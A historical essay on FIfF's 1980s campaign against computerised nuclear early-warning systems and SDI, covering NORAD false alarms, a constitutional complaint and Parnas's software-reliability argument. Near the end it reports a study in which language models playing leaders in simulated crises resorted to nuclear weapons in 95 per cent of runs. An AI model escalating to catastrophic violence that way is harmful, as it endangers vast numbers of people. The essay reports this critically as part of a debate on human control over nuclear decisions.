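# FIfF's critique of the Strategic Defense Initiative and of computers in nuclear command, 1983–1989

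## How West German computer scientists came to oppose nuclear command systems

The Forum Informatiker für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF, the Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility) is a German association of people who work in computing. About 250 of them founded it on 2 June 1984 in Bonn, then the West German capital. In its first years, its members wrote and campaigned against two military uses of computers. One was the early-warning and decision system, the network of sensors, computers and command posts that reports a missile attack and prepares the response. The other was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an American programme to intercept nuclear missiles in flight, partly from space. FIfF's members argued that nobody could make the computers in either system reliable enough. Most of the surviving texts from those years are by individual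 members and allies, who disagreed on some points.

### Missiles and warning times

In December 1979, in what became known as the double-track decision, the NATO governments offered the Soviet Union talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles and announced that they would station new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983 if the talks failed. They were worried about the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe from Soviet soil. NATO planned to answer it with 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, all in West Germany, and 464 cruise missiles spread over five countries. The FIfF member Ralf Streibl recounts in *Das Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) e.V* (2009) that the plan drove millions of West Germans to sign petitions, join blockades and form human chains, and that the protests peaked in the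 autumn of 1983. The talks brought no agreement. On 22 November 1983 the Bundestag, the West German parliament, voted for the deployment, and the first Pershing IIs arrived within days.

How much warning a missile gives depends largely on where it starts. One from a silo in the American Midwest takes about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union. The new missiles could reach the Russian heartland in a few minutes, and with unprecedented accuracy, according to an appeal to the members of the Bundestag that German History in Documents and Images (1983) reproduces. The appeal came from opponents of the deployment, and the two superpowers disagreed about whether a Pershing II could get as far as Moscow, but nobody disputed that its flight would last only minutes. (The cruise missiles flew at about the speed of an airliner and needed hours. The argument about minutes concerned the Pershing II and,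 in the other direction, the SS-20.)

In those minutes, satellites and radars had to detect the launch, computers had to combine the signals and sort out the harmless ones, officers had to judge the result, and a political leader had to be told, decide, and get an order to the launch crews. Half an hour leaves time to wait for a second sensor to confirm the first or to telephone the radar station, but with only five minutes, the people at the end of the chain must depend almost entirely on what the computers show them. Computer scientists had something to say about whether those computers were reliable.

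Short flight times also strengthened the case for an older idea, launch on warning. A state that launches on warning fires its nuclear missiles when its sensors report an attack, before the attack has landed, because it fears losing them on the ground. *Neue Militärtechnik* (Kreowski 2012), the reprint of a talk the Bremen computer scientist Hans-Jörg Kreowski gave in July 1984, traced this fear to improvements in missile accuracy. A few years earlier, nuclear missiles could reliably hit only large cities and industrial plants. Computer guidance had since made them accurate enough to threaten missile silos and command posts, and some experts therefore regarded the new missiles in Europe as first-strike weapons. Under launch on warning, a false alarm can lead a government to start a nuclear war, which West German critics called "Atomkrieg aus Versehen" (accidental nuclear war). Kreowski also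 said that the introduction of systems to trigger the counterstrike automatically was under discussion, but he did not claim that any were in service. The US government neither adopted launch on warning as its declared policy nor ruled it out.

President Ronald Reagan announced SDI in a television address on 23 March 1983, calling on scientists to find ways of making nuclear weapons useless, and it was immediately nicknamed "Star Wars". An early-warning system only reports attacking missiles so that others can decide whether to retaliate, but SDI was meant to destroy the missiles and their warheads in flight, and it would depend even more heavily on computers. In *Informatik und Militär*, a 1986 talk later reprinted in FIfF's journal, Kreowski (2011) listed what its battle-management software would have to do: register thousands of missile launches, pick out and follow a far larger number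 of warheads, tell them from decoys, and give the orders to destroy them. He said people in the field were speaking of ten million lines of code. His 1984 talk had included space weapons only as one item in a long list of new arms, but the 1986 talk gave SDI its own section. This matches the history of the movement, which began with the missiles and warning systems on West German soil and took up SDI as the American programme grew.

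### The 1983 declaration and the local groups

The first groups were local. In September 1982, a peace initiative in the computer science department of the Technical University of Berlin published a brochure titled "Was der Computer außer Rechnen noch kann" ("What else the computer can do besides arithmetic"). Two years later, Kreowski still referred his listeners to it for details of missile accuracy. A similar peace initiative formed in 1983 in the department of mathematics and computer science at the University of Bremen.

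In the summer of 1983 the protest spread beyond single departments through a declaration titled "Informatiker warnen vor dem programmierten Atomkrieg" ("Computer scientists warn of programmed nuclear war"). Several thousand computing professionals signed it, according to *Atomkrieg aus Versehen* (2012) by Stefan Hügel, then FIfF's chairman. That was a considerable number for a discipline that West German universities had taught under its own name only since about 1970.

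In 1983 Jörg Siekmann, a researcher in artificial intelligence, and his project colleagues wrote to every member of the Bundestag to warn that a computer error could cause a nuclear war and to contradict official assurances that early-warning systems were safe. Siekmann and his colleague Karl Hans Bläsius describe the letter in FIfF-Kommunikation's *40 Jahre FIfF* (2024). They write that many members replied, and that Willy Brandt brought up the letter in the debate of 22 November and urged the house to take its arguments seriously. Brandt, the former chancellor who chaired the Social Democrats, was a sympathetic reader who had addressed the peace movement's rally in Bonn a month earlier. Humanistische Union's *Friedensbewegung 1980er-Jahre BRD* (2026) includes that speech. The letter did not change the vote. Also in November, Siekmann and four other professors filed a constitutional complaint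 against West Germany's part in the early-warning and decision system.

In *Mahnen und Aufklären*, FIfF founding member Ute Bernhardt (2011) recalls that universities, professional bodies and the public at the time either did not know about the military side of computing or ignored it. Colleagues considered it disloyal to the profession even to ask how far military interests had shaped the field. By her account, this attitude lasted until television coverage of the Gulf War of 1990–91 showed computer-guided munitions. Two early books did address the subject. *Informatiker für Frieden, Informatik für Krieg* ("Computer scientists for peace, computer science for war") appeared in Berlin in 1983, before FIfF existed, and *Militarisierte Informatik* ("Militarised computer science") followed a year or two later. According to Bernhardt, the questions behind the founding of FIfF were what happens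 when computers become instruments of war, how the armed forces had influenced computer science, and whether computers could ever be reliable and secure enough for war, even if one thought war a good idea.

### The founding of FIfF

About 250 computer specialists met at the University of Bonn on 2 June 1984 and founded FIfF. They chose Christiane Floyd, professor of software engineering at the Technical University of Berlin, as its first chair. Forty years later she recalled in FIfF-Kommunikation that worldwide fear of nuclear war, whether deliberate or accidental, had been at its height at the time.

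FIfF's founders said openly that their model was Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American association that Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, date to 1981. Two CPSR members, Joseph Weizenbaum and Alan Borning, represented it at FIfF's founding meeting. Borning, of the University of Washington, was writing on computer reliability and nuclear war. Weizenbaum was better known. Born in Berlin, he had left Nazi Germany with his family as a boy and become a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he wrote the early conversation program ELIZA and later became one of the sharpest critics of artificial intelligence.

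In a lecture in Karlsruhe in July 1986 (reprinted in Ullrich, Knaut and Weizenbaum, *Ohne uns geht's nicht weiter*, 2021), he told an audience of German computer scientists that nobody could have developed modern weapons systems without their profession's willing help, and he called on the whole profession to stop giving it. He rejected the excuse that someone else would do the work, since any crime could be justified that way. Yet he granted that, as the world stood, a state needs its armed forces as a city needs its fire brigade.

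FIfF set out its aims in the first issue of its newsletter, the Rundbrief, in August 1984. The founding declaration, quoted in FIfF-Kommunikation, begins with concern about the growing entanglement of information technology and armaments and the "Militarisierung" (militarization) of the discipline that came with it. FIfF aimed to gather knowledge and experience about the effects of information technology on society and the environment and open it to discussion. It would focus at first on the close links between computer science, military technology and modern military strategy. It also wanted to strengthen the sense of responsibility among colleagues whose work involved these subjects, and to argue in public for peaceful and socially useful computing.

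Kreowski's report on the meeting, in the same issue, was blunter. Streibl quotes its statement of purpose, which was to investigate and criticise the use of computers in armament and in preparing and waging war, to make that use public, and to point out alternatives. Kreowski wrote that in the longer run the forum would also address the computer as a means of destroying jobs and of state control. State control was already a public issue. In 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court had stopped a national census and, in its judgment of 15 December, ruled that the constitution gave citizens a right to control the use of their personal data. Because the programme was so broad, the founders debated whether "Frieden" (peace) belonged in the name, though nobody seems to have doubted that war and the military had to be a central concern. The word stayed, but in 1988 the association replaced "Informatiker"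 in its name with "InformatikerInnen", a form that includes women.

Five members and allies appeared repeatedly in the debates that followed. Kreowski, a theoretician by training, told his audience in 1984 that he was an interested layman, not a military expert. He took up the subject because his own discipline had overtaken physics as the chief supplier of ideas for annihilation. Reinhard Keil-Slawik, who earlier published as Reinhard Keil, wrote the opening chapter of *Militarisierte Informatik*, a history of the computer "from the firing table to the combat robot". Bernhardt calls it the first scholarly treatment of that history in German. Fanny-Michaela Reisin contributed a chapter on software engineering, which she described as the history of a crisis that the field had never mastered. Rudolf Wilhelm co-edited the book and wrote a manuscript on SDI with Reisin, titled "Der Wahn als Waffe"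 ("Delusion as a weapon").

Siekmann was an artificial intelligence researcher, so his opponents could hardly dismiss him as ignorant of computers. He had earned his doctorate in the field at the University of Essex in 1976. In 1983, the year of the letter and the complaint, he took up the first German chair of computer science and artificial intelligence, in Kaiserslautern.

### Three positions

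Writers for FIfF raised two independent objections. Kreowski said in 1984 that the unreliability of military computer systems was not a "Kinderkrankheit" (teething trouble) that skilled engineers with enough money would soon cure. In 1986 he went further and called computer science for war irresponsible because it makes killing easier as well as adding the danger of failure. His objection to making killing easier would apply even to a system that never failed.

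David Parnas, a North American software engineer whom FIfF's members often cited, considered defence work legitimate and had done it himself. He left an SDI advisory panel in 1985 because he believed nobody could test the software well enough to expect it to work the first time it was needed. In an essay that Hügel quotes, he argued that a shield its owners cannot trust is of no use to any nation.

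The defenders of early-warning systems and of SDI argued that engineers could contain computer failures with independent sensors, thorough testing and software divided so that a failure in one part would not bring down the others. They added that, in the warning systems, officers and political leaders stood between a computer's report and any decision to fire.

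## Whether a false alarm could start a nuclear war

In November 1983, five professors from computer science, physics and law filed a complaint with the Federal Constitutional Court against West Germany's part in the early-warning and decision system. They were Siekmann, Wolfgang Däubler, Wolfgang Gebhardt, Klaus Haefner and Wilhelm Steinmüller. FIfF did not yet exist, but Hügel later wrote that the association's history began with the complaint.

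### The complaint

The five said in their press release that NATO was running and extending a warning system in West Germany so that it could answer a Soviet first strike while the missiles were still in the air. The short flight times left a few minutes for a complex computer network to report the attack and for the American president to decide on the response. The five held that neither machines nor people could tell a real attack from an apparent one so quickly. If NATO mistook a false alarm for an attack, it would fire first without knowing it, the Warsaw Pact would fire back, and the explosions would devastate West Germany. The five thought such an error very likely and pointed to the known failures at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that runs North American missile warning.

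They concluded that the federal government violated their right to life under Article 2 of the constitution by running this system with its allies. They added that having to live under the permanent threat of an unreliable system violated their dignity and liberty.

In October 1984 the five sent the court more evidence, much of it about people. Manfred Wörner, the defence minister, had dismissed General Günter Kießling on allegations that proved false. A committee of inquiry found that Wörner could not have recognised the errors in the report because the responsible superiors had already checked it. The five asked whether a warning system could deceive a minister or a president in the same way. Wörner had far more than a few minutes to decide. They also cited President Reagan's joke during a microphone test that he had outlawed Russia and that bombing would begin in five minutes. The joke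 made them doubt that the psychological barriers to a nuclear attack were high enough, but it is weak evidence of how a president would act on a real warning.

The other two additions were technical. The US Defense Department had disclosed serious faults in Texas Instruments chips for military use. According to the data available to the five, threat evaluation produced a false alarm almost every day at the middle level of decision-making.

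### What happened at NORAD

In the American system, satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and ground radars then tracked the missiles. NORAD, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, combined the data and sent its analysis to the Pentagon, a reserve command post in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers. These three command posts also received some of the sensor data directly. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a report by two senators, describes this arrangement. The US Senate published the report, so critics could read it before the complaint, but most of the internal memos became public only decades later.

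On 9 November 1979 a simulated mass attack, meant for a test, appeared on NORAD's live display as more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a secret report, which William Odom forwarded through the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. By Brown's account they dismissed the attack in under six minutes; the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment at eight. No nuclear-armed aircraft moved, but ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the command post without the president aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

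Investigators never established how the test data had entered the system as real. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months that nobody had managed to reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. In the same month, according to the U.S. Defense Department's *NORAD Events* (1980), test data entered the system as real twice more.

The alarms of 1980 had a different cause. On 28 May the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the reserve post's screen showed 9,000. Nobody acted on it. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed many more. The U.S. Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter, puts the number at 200. Within two minutes the duty controller had sent the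 bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. NORAD said that it had detected no missiles. Twelve minutes into the incident, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, and then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The officers ended the alert half an hour after the first display.

To find the fault, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration, and on 6 June the error recurred. Strategic Air Command's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD switched to a backup computer, and engineers traced the error to a 46-cent chip in a device that packed NORAD's results into messages. To test the lines, the device continuously sent a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's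 own screens received their data by another route and stayed clear, and its staff could not see the messages going to everyone else. NORAD later added a display of outgoing messages and removed the missile counts from the test message.

In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again, so even this explanation had a gap. Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside Brown's sentence.

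Accounts of the best-known episode still conflict. Odom is said to have woken Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning with reports of 250 missiles, then 2,200, and to have told him it was a false alarm a minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019), revised after further declassification, dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits the time of night. Kimball nevertheless attributes the alarm to the stray simulation, which caused the November one.

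### How often the alarms came

Whether false alarms came almost daily depends on what counts as a false alarm. When a sensor or computer reported something, the command posts held a telephone conference, of which there were three levels. Hart and Goldwater give the numbers.

| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
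| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel and the president | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences took place several times a day, but they are poor evidence of false alarms, because sensors had picked up something real and harmless or technicians had moved or adjusted the sensors. A Pentagon official told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fast Track For C3I* that the warning system had to observe and assess about 500 missile launches a year by the Soviet Union, the United States and others. Conferences about a possible threat took place every four or five days in 1979 and every two or three days in early 1980. At the middle level, threat assessment, there were four conferences in eighteen months. One followed a real Soviet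 training launch, one a falling rocket body, and two the computer failures of November and June.

So the figure in the complaint is too high for 1979 and 1980 if it counts only possible threats. But the rate was rising, and the five complainants may have had later data. NORAD's spokesmen said that random failures of computers and communications equipment, the kind that most concerned the complainants, happened two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no records of them before June 1980.

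The most famous false alarm of the period occurred on 26 September 1983, two months before the five professors filed their complaint, when a Soviet satellite reported five American missiles. Regulations required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to pass the warning on. He thought it unlikely that the Americans would attack with only five missiles, and judged the alarm false. The incident played no part in the complaint because it became public only years later.

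### The official reply

American officials conceded the errors and expected more, but argued that a false report on a screen was far from enough to start a war. Satellites and radars observe different physical effects, so one fault is unlikely to mislead both. Officers could also compare NORAD's analysis with data directly from the sensors. In June 1980 they knew something was wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and different command posts received different numbers. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had corrected the machines, and that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war.

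The precautions were modest as well. Starting a bomber's engines protects it from destruction on the ground, and the crew can switch them off again. Brown (1980) reminded Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that nuclear-armed bombers had flown around the clock in the 1950s and 1960s. Idling a few engines was a far smaller step. Brown was confident that the human safeguards would catch every false alert and saw "no chance" that ambiguous computer data would lead to an irretrievable step. He held this view privately too. In his secret memo of 7 June, he still trusted the people, although he wrote that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was very serious.

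Judging by the record, he was right. Officers caught every known false alarm, and none ever led to a missile attack conference. This is strong evidence against the complainants' claim of a "very high" probability, if they meant the probability of war. Computer errors are common, but one can lead to war only if several people with other sources of information fail to catch it.

The record is weaker evidence that the people would always succeed. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a minute-by-minute reconstruction, points out that on 3 June NORAD reported no detections within minutes, yet the Pentagon's duty officer convened one conference and then raised it to the next level, which caused an aircraft to take off. Hart and Goldwater described the second conference as a way of closing the incident. The paper calls that far too generous and finds that officers followed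 their checklists even when their own sensors contradicted the screen. On 6 June, when everybody knew the system was producing errors, the crews ran to their bombers again.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, objects that the alarms came at lucky moments. If one had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation, officers might have launched the bombers or done worse. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American diplomats briefed the NATO allies, partly because they feared that Moscow would use the incident against the new missiles for Europe, which NATO was to decide on two weeks later.

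The time available to check an alarm also differs, and the official reply does not address this. NORAD had time to spend six minutes dismissing an alarm about missiles from Soviet silos, though submarines could be much closer. The same check would use up nearly all the available time if a missile arrived in six or eight minutes. The NORAD incidents therefore support the complaint only by analogy. They show how a warning system can fail and how long people need to notice the failure, but they happened in a different system from the one on West German soil.

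### Whether anyone had automated the launch

Some of the public alarm of the early 1980s came from the idea that computers might fire the missiles themselves. The five professors' argument did not depend on this idea, since they assumed that a president would make the decision. In 1984, Kreowski described automatic counterstrikes only as under discussion. American officials denied that computers controlled the response, and Hart and Goldwater wrote that only trained personnel could order any action on a warning. The declassified memos on the 1979 and 1980 alarms do not contradict these statements and contain no evidence of an automatic launch system in Europe.

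A person who has the final say may still have little time to decide. According to the National Security Archive, the analyst Bruce Blair saw the safeguards weaken in the late 1970s, when American war plans came to include an option close to launch on warning. The closest thing to an automatic system was Perimeter, which the Soviet Union developed during the 1980s. It would let a few officers in a bunker launch a retaliatory strike if nuclear explosions had occurred and contact with the leadership had been lost. Western critics did not know of Perimeter when the complaint was before the court.

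### The Constitutional Court

The court declined to hear the complaint. In its 1984 decision (2 BvR 1775/83), which Hügel quotes, it explained that a mere danger to a basic right can count as a violation only if a court can say something definite about how large and how likely the danger is. The court could not do so here, because how near the danger was depended largely on a foreign sovereign state's decisions and on shifting political and military conditions, which no reliable method could establish in advance.

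The same court had reasoned this way about the missiles themselves on 16 December 1983. In the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Pershing II and Cruise Missile ... Decision I* (1983), the complainants also feared that a technical failure could set off a Soviet counterstrike by mistake. The judges compared the case with nuclear power stations, whose risks to life they had been willing to consider because scientists could examine the main sources of danger. The Soviet leadership's intentions could not be examined in the same way, and the judges could not hold the West German state responsible for what another state decided of its own will. They concluded that judging such risks was the job of the government and parliament.

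Neither ruling addressed whether the warning computers were reliable. The complainants had presented the danger as a technical question that experts could assess, but the court treated it as a political one. Hügel concluded that people who want to change such policies should act politically and not rely on courts.

### Why a crisis changes the meaning of an alarm

A simple calculation with invented numbers helps show what engineers can and cannot know about false alarms. Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm a year and detects every real attack. The share of alarms that are real is then the yearly rate of attacks divided by the yearly rate of all alarms.

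If a warning system gives one false alarm a year and real attacks come once in 1,000 years, then 1,000 years bring 1,000 false alarms and one real one, so 1 alarm in 1,001 is real. An officer who sees an attack on the screen can be almost certain that it is an error. If a crisis raises the rate of attacks to one in ten years, ten years bring ten false alarms and one real one, so 1 alarm in 11 is real. The same picture on the screen is then 91 times as likely to show a real attack, although the sensors and software have not changed.

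A leader who fired at those odds would be wrong ten times out of eleven, but may fire anyway if they believe that waiting means losing the missiles. Better equipment helps less than one might hope, because people have more reason to believe an alarm when false ones are rare. If engineers cut the false alarms to one in ten years, there would be fewer occasions for a mistake, but half of all alarms in the crisis would be real, so each would be more believable.

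In practice, officers consider the political situation when judging whether an alarm is real. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland reported echoes from the moon as a missile attack, and one reason to doubt the report was that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. But four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Staack, Bläsius and Schwalb (2022) argued in *Atomkriegsrisiko aus Versehen und Ukraine-Krieg* that a government already expecting an attack will tend to take a false alarm for a real one.

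The calculation also supports part of the court's reasoning. Engineers can count false alarms but cannot measure the rate of attacks, which depends on what foreign governments decide. This does not mean that the danger is small or that the state may ignore it.

### From computers to AI

Critics of the warning systems generally did not think the computers could simply be removed. Borning (1987), who had represented CPSR at FIfF's founding, wrote in *Computer system reliability and nuclear war* that removing them was impossible at the time because nuclear strategies required such short warning times that only computers could analyse the data and control the communications. On this argument, the root of the problem is the strategy, which more reliable computers would not change. In the same year, Siekmann and Karl Hans Bläsius published a long article on early-warning and decision systems in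 *Informatik-Spektrum*, a German computing journal.

Bläsius and Siekmann returned to the subject a generation later in *KI in militärischen Frühwarnsystemen* (2021). They expect faster missiles and a growing number of sensors to push armed forces towards using artificial intelligence (AI) to classify signals and propose decisions. They doubt that this will make the results more certain, because the data are vague and incomplete, and any conclusion that a person or a program draws from them holds only with some probability. A program may also weigh hundreds of features and be unable to give a simple reason for its conclusion. Officers have only a few minutes, so they cannot check the conclusion and for the most part can only believe it.

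They accept that a machine might sometimes judge better than a person. In January 2020, days after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian air-defence crew expecting an American attack shot down a Ukrainian airliner. They suggest that a machine might have held fire based on the size of the radar signal and the flight plans. But they think a machine in Petrov's place might have treated the alarm as real, because the satellite was working correctly and the facts pointed to an attack. In both cases political tension made an attack seem plausible. The Iranian crew probably gave it too much weight, while Petrov judged the alarm false in spite of it. Programmers would have to decide in advance how much weight to give such factors, and they cannot foresee how that decision would affect a particular alarm.

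Bläsius and Siekmann give the example of Preview, an AI system that the German armed forces have been developing since 2018 to forecast crises and wars. They know of no link between Preview and nuclear warning. But if officials judging an alarm also had a forecast of war in front of them, the forecast could sway them towards believing the alarm.

Bläsius has since made a starker claim about the long-run danger. *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null* (Marischka 2026) quotes it from his new book on AI and war: an event whose probability stays permanently above zero is certain to happen eventually. Mathematically, this does not follow if the risk falls fast enough. With a constant risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, independent from year to year, the chance of at least one accidental war is about 10 per cent after a century and eventually approaches certainty. But if the risk started at 1 per cent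 and halved every year, it would always stay above zero and the total would never reach 2 per cent. The argument holds if the risk stays constant, which is a good reason to keep lowering it.

Writers disagree about whether AI changes the problem or only intensifies it. The 2023 reconstruction of the June alarms leans towards the second view. It argues that a human in the loop guaranteed little in 1980, when the screen showed only random numbers, and would guarantee no more if the screen showed a sophisticated assessment that nobody at NORAD could explain. A June 2026 essay from the Irregular Warfare Center argues that the military AI now being built is shortening the time Petrov had between detection and decision. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* judges past nuclear command systems highly reliable and safe, a more favourable verdict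 than FIfF's members gave. To preserve that reliability and safety, the paper proposes barring AI from the most critical systems, because engineers cannot give adequate assurance of how it will behave.

Singer (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more likely dangers. He discusses a King's College London study in which language models playing out international crises resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulations. The models were playing leaders in a crisis, so the result is weak evidence of how well a program would recognise a false alarm.

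In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, which appears to include early warning. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision itself. Neither commitment is a binding treaty or sets a minimum time for the human to decide.

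## Whether missile-defence software could be trusted

The officers who caught the false alarms at NORAD could telephone one another and check other sensors. A missile shield would leave much less time for that. The Eastport Study Group, the Pentagon's advisory panel on battle-management computing, set out the timetable in *Summer Study 1985* (1985). A missile's rocket burns for a few minutes, and is then bright, fragile and easy to find. The missile next releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. When the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, the defenders may have only 40 seconds left. Software would have to track the missiles and warheads through all these stages and assign weapons to them with little human help.

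Parnas belonged to this panel until 28 June 1985, when he resigned and enclosed eight short essays with his letter. Jon Jacky, an American critic of military computing, had already raised the subject in that month's *Atlantic*, in an article titled "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute". In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky says he believes it was the first article in a popular magazine to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI. But Parnas had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, and his essays became the standard statement of the case.

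### Parnas's argument

Parnas (1985) begins *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. Most older products behave continuously. A slightly heavier load bends a beam slightly more, so an engineer who tests a few loads learns a good deal about the loads in between. A program's behaviour can change abruptly, because a tiny change in the input may send the computer down a different path, and a large program has far more possible states than anyone can test. Computer circuits also have many states, but they consist largely of copies of small parts that engineers can test completely, while software seldom has this kind of repetition.

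Programmers cope with errors by testing a program, correcting it, and releasing it once new errors turn up slowly enough for management to accept. Users then find more. The armed forces worked the same way. Helicopters took programmers out to Navy ships, and debugging notes remained on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. Parnas argued that SDI's battle-management software could never go through this process.

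The trouble would begin with the specification, the precise statement of what the program must do. Software that aims weapons contains assumptions about its targets, such as how they move and which signals are noise. The Soviet Union would decide how its warheads and decoys behaved and could change some of their features on the day of the battle. American programmers also would not know which of their sensors, computers and communication links would survive an attack. Parnas had seen programs keep working after parts of a system failed, but only where engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear war.

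No one could test the shield realistically before its first use, because that would require staging a full nuclear attack. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software requires ground tests and then flights under conditions close to combat, and errors still appear in battle. If an error appeared in the shield's software during a real attack, the war would be over before a programmer could find it.

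The software's size would make everything harder. Each kind of sensor and weapon would need its own large program, and different teams would go on changing these programs after deployment. Parnas concluded that Americans could never be confident they had succeeded. On this view, the shield might work, but nobody would have good grounds for relying on it.

### Why he expected no help from better tools

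Parnas had tried the best available methods himself. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to rebuild an existing program using the techniques that academics recommended, to show that the techniques worked. The project was supposed to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. The techniques reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and they worked best for people who had built a similar system before, whereas nobody had built anything like SDI. He thought new programming languages would make little difference, since the old ones had not been a major problem in the Navy project.

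Parnas was harsher about artificial intelligence, which at the time often meant programs that applied rules of thumb researchers had collected by interviewing experts. He found such rules inconsistent and incomplete. Programmers added another whenever a case went wrong, until nobody could predict what the program would do. He also doubted that any human being could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, which would leave SDI researchers with no experts to interview.

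Automatic programming, in which a computer writes the program from a specification, had been promised since the 1940s, when the term meant having a machine punch the holes in paper tape. Parnas regarded it as another name for programming in a more convenient language. People also make mistakes in specifications, and for SDI nobody had the information to write a trustworthy one.

He made the same objection to formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that performed neat mathematical tasks. He knew of only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it rested on very unrealistic assumptions. Long proofs that only their author reads tend to contain mistakes. Even a flawless proof would show only that the program matched the specification,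 which might be wrong.

### German readers and Kreowski's scenario

The argument soon appeared in German. In March 1986 the essay magazine *Kursbuch* devoted issue 83 to the dispute over SDI and printed "Software Wars", an open letter from Parnas to an official at the US Defense Department. Early in 1987 *Informatik-Spektrum* published his *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I am not working on SDI"), in which he presented his refusal as a matter of professional responsibility (Parnas 1987).

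Kreowski spoke at FIfF's annual conference in Berlin in October 1986. Löwe, Schmidt and Wilhelm (1987) published the proceedings as *Umdenken in der Informatik* ("Rethinking computer science"). Kreowski's reading list included the *Kursbuch* letter and the Pentagon's own study of SDI computing. He said that the software would run to about ten million lines, and that it would have to solve several unsolved algorithmic problems and work more reliably than computer scientists then thought possible. He did not name the problems, and his talk adds little to Parnas's technical argument.

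His own contribution was a story set some time between 1995 and 2005. Technicians test the electrical systems of seven American battle stations in space by sending radio signals to switch off part of their power. A design and programming error causes the stations' computers to register this as an attack and raise the alarm. The Soviet Union has been behaving aggressively in the Middle East, so an attack seems likely, and the president orders three nuclear missiles to be fired at targets around Moscow. Soviet submarines fire back before the two leaders can clear up the mistake by telephone. Hundreds of people die. An inquiry blames a chain of unfortunate circumstances and recommends measures to exclude human error.

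Kreowski was thinking of two real disasters of that year: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the reactor accident at Chernobyl, which had also begun with an electrical test. In both cases, he said, people blamed human failure so they would not have to reconsider the technology.

Parnas feared a shield that would let warheads through during an attack, while Kreowski's story describes one that reports an attack when there is none. Engineers cannot fix both faults by adjusting the threshold at which the software treats a doubtful signal as hostile, because lowering it would make the software miss fewer real attacks but react to more false alarms.

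According to the Eastport Study Group, none of the planned space weapons could damage anything on the ground. A shield that fired by mistake might destroy a satellite or a civilian rocket, and in Kreowski's story the president, not the shield, turns the error into a nuclear exchange. The danger therefore depends on whether leaders would believe a false alarm in a crisis. The story describes one way this could happen but does not show how likely it is. The Eastport group also thought the shield's sensors could warn of an attack earlier and give people more time to decide, an advantage Kreowski left out.

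### What a theorem can and cannot rule out

In his 1984 talk, Kreowski had argued more broadly that no scientific method could guarantee that programs were free of errors, and that the general problem was provably unsolvable.

The theorem goes back to the work of the British mathematician Alan Turing in 1936. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether any given program would ever raise an alarm. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the answer is "no", the program raises an alarm, and if the answer is "yes", it stays silent. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no checker can be right about all programs.

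The theorem is a weak argument against SDI, though, because it rules out only a checker for all programs, and SDI needed a proof for one. Programmers can prove that a short program for adding two numbers is correct, and they can write larger ones with a proof in mind. In the same passage Kreowski mentioned a more serious difficulty, mistaken requirements. A system that meets mistaken requirements does the wrong thing, and a proof cannot detect this because it shows only that the program meets the requirements.

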